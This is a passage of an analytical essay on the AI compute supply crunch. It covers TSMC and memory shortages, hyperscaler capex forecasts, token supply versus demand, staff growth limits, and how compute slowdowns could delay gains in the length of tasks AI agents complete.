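A year later, dies were scarce too. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of packaging and of TSMC's two most advanced generations of dies. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had said in June that demand exceeded supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

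TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027, according to a Korean report on its October results, 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. The company says demand exceeds supply even after accounting for customers' finances and electricity supply. A supplier benefits from describing demand as strong, but TSMC is investing $60 billion to $64 billion of its own money this year and would lose heavily if it built too much.

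TSMC's total production capacity has historically grown only about 5% to 9% a year. The company now puts most new capacity into advanced chips and expects to double output of its newest generation, 2nm, in 2027, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. New factories take longer. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported that a plant TSMC announced in October should begin mass production in the first half of 2028. Spending more today can therefore do little to raise the supply of dies for AI chips in 2027, except by taking capacity from other products.

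Prices show the memory shortage most clearly. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, revenue from DRAM (the working memory in computers and the basis of HBM) rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%. A standard memory chip that cost $8.70 in October 2025 cost $48 in September 2026. Phone and PC shipments fell about 20%, and suppliers expect shortages to last into 2028 or beyond.

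AI agents add to the shortage because much of their work, such as running code, happens on ordinary servers with ordinary memory. HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter, although HBM revenue nearly doubled, because revenue from other DRAM grew faster.

Memory prices also inflate capex. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that large cloud companies' capex will rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory's share growing from 47% to 68%. If their capex was $100 in 2025, the forecast implies:

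| Year | Total capex | Memory | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $198 | $93 | $105 |
| 2027 | $297 | $202 | $95 |

Total spending would rise by 50% in 2027, but spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9%. This forecast looks too extreme. If memory took 47% of the roughly $777 billion that analysts expect five hyperscalers to spend in 2026, it would cost $365 billion, almost as much as FactSet expects hyperscalers to spend on all processors and servers. The forecast's direction is more credible than its size, since TSMC expects its revenue to grow about 44% in 2026, half as fast as hyperscalers' capex.

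TrendForce expects DRAM price rises to slow from 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026 to 0–5% a quarter in late 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Prices would still rise 8–31% over 2027. The usual 30% yearly gain in computation per dollar may therefore not appear, and capex growth of 70% would then add less capacity than the trend suggests.

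### Demand for AI output and research computing

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce and how many tokens people want. To estimate supply, Emberson and Sevilla imagined that all of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. They calculated how long the chips would take to do the arithmetic and move data from memory, then adjusted the result to fit 111 real tests.

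| Input for each 1,000 tokens of output | Possible output |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (general use) | 20 billion tokens per second |
| 25,000 tokens (typical coding agent) | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens (long agent task) | 500 million |

Chips produce one-fortieth as much output in long agent tasks as in general use, so the spread of agents can cause a shortage even if people don't ask for more output. For a model of fixed size, the supply of output grows by a factor of about 3.4 a year.

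Emberson and Sevilla used several rough indicators of demand. The number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold a year, and so has the estimated total for all providers. They also calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, these engineers alone would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. At the top of that range, the chips could not keep up with long tasks.

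If demand and supply are equal today, and demand grows tenfold in a year while supply grows 3.4-fold, demand will then be about three times supply. But the tenfold figure counts tokens that providers delivered, which they could do only by serving smaller or more efficient models, using their chips more fully, or both. Epoch AI acknowledges that the figure therefore doesn't measure demand for a fixed model at a fixed price. The shortage is better established than the threefold gap. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that GPU rental prices had risen early that year and that Anthropic's paying customers had run into usage limits and outages.

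A shortage forces developers to choose between serving customers and doing research. Suppose a developer splits 100 units of computing capacity evenly between inference, which serves customers, and R&D, and its total capacity grows 3.4-fold in a year. If inference grows fivefold, it takes 250 of the 340 units, and R&D grows only 1.8-fold, from 50 units to 90. If inference grows sixfold, R&D shrinks to 40 units. More efficient models would ease this trade-off.

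The developer can also raise prices or limit use, which protects research and brings in money for more chips. Anthropic has capped use at peak hours. It also schedules training around those hours, according to Axios, so customers already affect when its research can run. Competition limits how far a developer can go. When Anthropic introduced its caps, OpenAI said it would double its own usage allowances.

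### The limits of staff growth

Staff growth has no limit as clear as the supply of chips, but present rates can't continue for long. If OpenAI reaches 8,000 employees at the end of 2026 and keeps growing 2.1-fold a year, it will have about 156,000 at the end of 2030. Anthropic, growing 2.7-fold a year, would have about 360,000. Together they would employ nearly as many people as the 523,000 AI authors and inventors Stanford HAI counted in 21 countries.

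Developers can hire salespeople and engineers from a huge labor market, so they would run short of experienced researchers first. At Anthropic's current cost of about $1.9 million per employee, a staff of 360,000 would cost nearly $700 billion a year.

The research model gives a rough idea of what would happen if staff numbers stopped growing. In Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, research input grew at a continuous rate of 1.15. Staff had a weight of 0.33 and grew at a rate of 0.85, so without staff growth the rate would be

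1.15 − 0.33 × 0.85 = 0.87

Algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow 2.3 times a year instead of 3. If the computation used in training still grew 4.5 times a year, effective compute would grow about 10 times a year instead of 13.5.

That loss is fairly small because chips account for most of the growth in both training and research. If staff had a weight of 0.67 and computing only 0.33, efficiency would grow just 1.6 times a year and effective compute about 7 times. The loss would also be larger if extra chips were of little use without people to plan the experiments, and smaller if AI agents took over part of the researchers' work, as they have begun to do.

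### What slower growth would do to progress

Slower growth in computing power would matter more. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated the effect on METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete.

Their model assumes that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve only through computing spent on experiments. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Under the model, this implies that

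future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

In OpenAI's data, the time horizon has doubled about as often as R&D compute. If that continued but R&D compute doubled only once a year, the time horizon would also double about once a year, instead of every seven months. If spending stayed flat and chips improved 30% a year, each doubling of the time horizon would take more than two and a half years.

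As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in one family share nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them mostly reflect computation. In both families, time horizon rose with training computation in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, with similar slopes. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and two families provide only limited evidence.

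The forecast is based on OpenAI's September 2025 projection of its own spending, which implies that computing power will grow at about its past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
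| One-week tasks, 50% success, with diminishing returns to computation | 7 years |

Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. Adding staff to the model changes little, even with a weight of 0.67 for labor in research. If staff kept growing while compute growth halved, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

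The forecast depends heavily on the initial doubling time. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly five doublings from Claude Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours in November 2025. If each doubling takes seven months, AI reaches one-month tasks in late 2028. If each takes four months, as more recent data suggest, AI reaches them in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown starts, and most of the four-year delay disappears.

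The faster pace also casts doubt on the strict link between compute and time horizon. In late 2024, growth in the time horizon sped up much more than growth in OpenAI's computing capacity, probably because of reasoning models. Another new method could raise the pace again without more chips. OpenAI's projection also predates the 2026 surge in revenue, so the slowdown may come later or be milder than projected.

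Whitfill and colleagues also assume that AI researchers could not speed up progress on a fixed supply of chips. The delays they estimate apply only as long as experiments, and therefore chips, remain the main limit on research.
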